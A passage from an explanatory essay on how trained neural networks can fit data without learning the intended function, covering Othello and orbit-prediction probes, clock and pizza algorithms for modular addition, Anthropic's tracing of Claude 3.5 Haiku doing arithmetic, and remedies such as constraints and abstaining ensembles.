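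A transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, and an untrained one scored 0.71. Training raised a recurrent network's score from 0.23 to 0.63. The models' preferred moves were legal about 90% of the time or more, which requires some information about the board. Models fine-tuned to reconstruct the whole board often produced one that contained errors but still allowed exactly the right set of moves. To predict the next move, a model has little need to distinguish two boards that allow the same moves.

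They also trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. On systems it hadn't seen, its predictions of the planets' positions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force between a planet and its sun. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. Finally, they used a program to search for a formula that matched the transformer's predictions.

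The search produced a different incorrect formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. When the researchers gave a simple model the true masses and positions instead, the same search found Newton's law. The transformer's ability to predict orbits therefore didn't carry over to forces.

The probe can only check for a system that someone has specified in advance. If a model fails, we learn that it doesn't extrapolate from the board or from Newton's variables, but not what it does instead. The result also depends on the fine-tuning procedure and describes what the model learns during fine-tuning, while the original network still predicts orbits almost perfectly.

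### Reading the algorithm from the weights

If we fully understood how a network computes its outputs, we would know what it does on every input, including those we haven't tested. Researchers have come closest to this with small networks that add numbers modulo some $p$, the task in which Power and colleagues discovered grokking. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained such networks with $p=59$ and reported that they can use different algorithms.

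Both place the number $a$ on a circle at the angle $wa$, where $w$ is a multiple of $2\pi/59$. The *clock* algorithm is the one that Nanda and colleagues had found, which adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates. The *pizza* algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points and works out the answer from the midpoint's direction. These are the scores that they give to a possible answer $c$:

$$\text{clock: }\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),\qquad \text{pizza: }\Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}2\Big|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

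Both scores are highest at the correct answer, but the pizza score is small when $a$ and $b$ lie almost opposite each other. On an ordinary clock face, for example, the midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. A network can compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that pairs opposite each other on one circle aren't opposite on another.

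Zhong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one whose attention they held fixed. Attention is the part of a transformer that sets how much each position in the input contributes to the others, and it can be used to multiply. In the network with fixed attention, the correct answer's score depended strongly on $a-b$. When they kept only one of that network's circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores and the clock formula about 75%. That single circle gave the right answer for 32.8% of pairs, and three circles together for 91.4%. The standard transformer's scores depended much less on $a-b$, and it needed only three circles to get every pair right.

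Both complete networks had perfect accuracy. There are only 3,481 pairs of numbers, so we could test all of them, but we still couldn't tell the networks apart by their answers. In this case, we can use the weights and scores to see how each network gets its answers.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later disputed that the algorithms are different. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they describe both as versions of one strategy, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number below 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. Only 10, for example, leaves the remainders 3 and 10. The networks' method is similar but less exact. Each circle narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and the correct answer is the one that all the circles support. The number of circles needed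 grows only with the logarithm of $p$.

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, much of the same team (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) then reanalysed two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. They found nearly the same flat disc in the first layer after attention in both networks. The midpoints of the pizza algorithm would form this disc, but it also appeared in the network that was supposed to use the clock algorithm. They conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in training. Zhong and colleagues did measure a real difference in how the final scores depend on $a-b$. Whether this amounts to two algorithms depends on how much detail a description of an algorithm should include, and there is no agreed answer even for a network this small.

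For large language models, researchers can trace some individual computations but can't determine the whole function. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, adds 36 and 59. One group of internal features computed the rough size of the sum while another computed its last digit. They reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that several language models do arithmetic with a large collection of rules of thumb, each covering some of the inputs. If much of a model works like this, the function it has learned may have no short description. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, still list extracting simple laws from large trained networks as an unsolved problem.

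Explanations of large models also need testing. We can compare an explanation of a modular addition network with the network itself on every possible input, but we can check an explanation of a language model only on a sample of texts. If the explanation matches the model on all 10,000 texts in a sample, the two could still differ on up to 0.03% of texts from the same distribution, again by the rule of three.

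### When the function remains undetermined

If designers can't establish which function a network has learned, they can collect labelled examples that separate the candidate functions. The most useful examples are those for which the candidates give different outputs. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of the training levels supplied such examples. If each new label rules out half of the remaining candidates, ten labels reduce 1,000 candidates to about one. But somebody has to know or suspect what the candidates are, and the informative cases may be rare, expensive or dangerous to collect.

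Designers can also build in what they already know. In the epidemic model of D'Amour and colleagues, early case counts determine the growth rate $\beta-1/\tau$ but not the size of the peak. The researchers note that epidemiologists narrow the range of possible peaks with outside data, such as data on how the virus develops in patients. If such data show that people stay infectious for five days ($\tau=5$), a growth rate of 0.3 requires $\beta=0.5$, and the predicted share of people infected at the peak is 23%.

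Liu and colleagues applied a constraint of this kind to planetary orbits. For short time steps $\Delta t$, Newton's laws give a planet's next position from its last two,

$$\vec r_{t+1}\approx2\vec r_t-\vec r_{t-1}-(\Delta t)^2\,\frac{GM\,\vec r_t}{\|\vec r_t\|^3},$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant and $M$ is the mass of the sun. They trained transformers on simulated orbits, with positions given as plain numbers, and varied how many past positions each could use. Then they tried to recover physical quantities as weighted sums of the network's internal activations. With 100 past positions, the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse could be recovered almost perfectly ($R^2\approx0.998$), but the force less well (about 0.9). With two past positions the force could be recovered almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well.

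Someone could limit the network to two positions without knowing the law of gravity, as long as they knew that the next position doesn't depend on the distant past. But the networks given more past positions predicted orbits more accurately, so choosing by prediction error would have selected a network that had learned ellipses. The researchers speculate that a network that computes forces would cope better with unfamiliar situations. Their method finds only quantities that someone thinks to look for, and the network may not use a quantity that can be recovered from its activations.

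When more data and known constraints still leave several candidate functions, a system can run several of them and abstain when their answers differ. If at least one candidate is right on an input, any answer they all give is right. However, the system answers less often. A system made from two of the ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their seeds would abstain on about half of the ObjectNet pictures.

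Agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because candidates can share mistakes, as the 100 fine-tuned BERTs did. If two of the ResNets answered only the ordinary ImageNet pictures on which they agree, between about 10% and 19% of their answers would be wrong, based on their error and disagreement rates, compared with 24% for one ResNet alone. Heads trained to disagree, as in DivDis, are more likely to expose a shared shortcut, but they can still agree on a wrong answer if none has learned the right feature.
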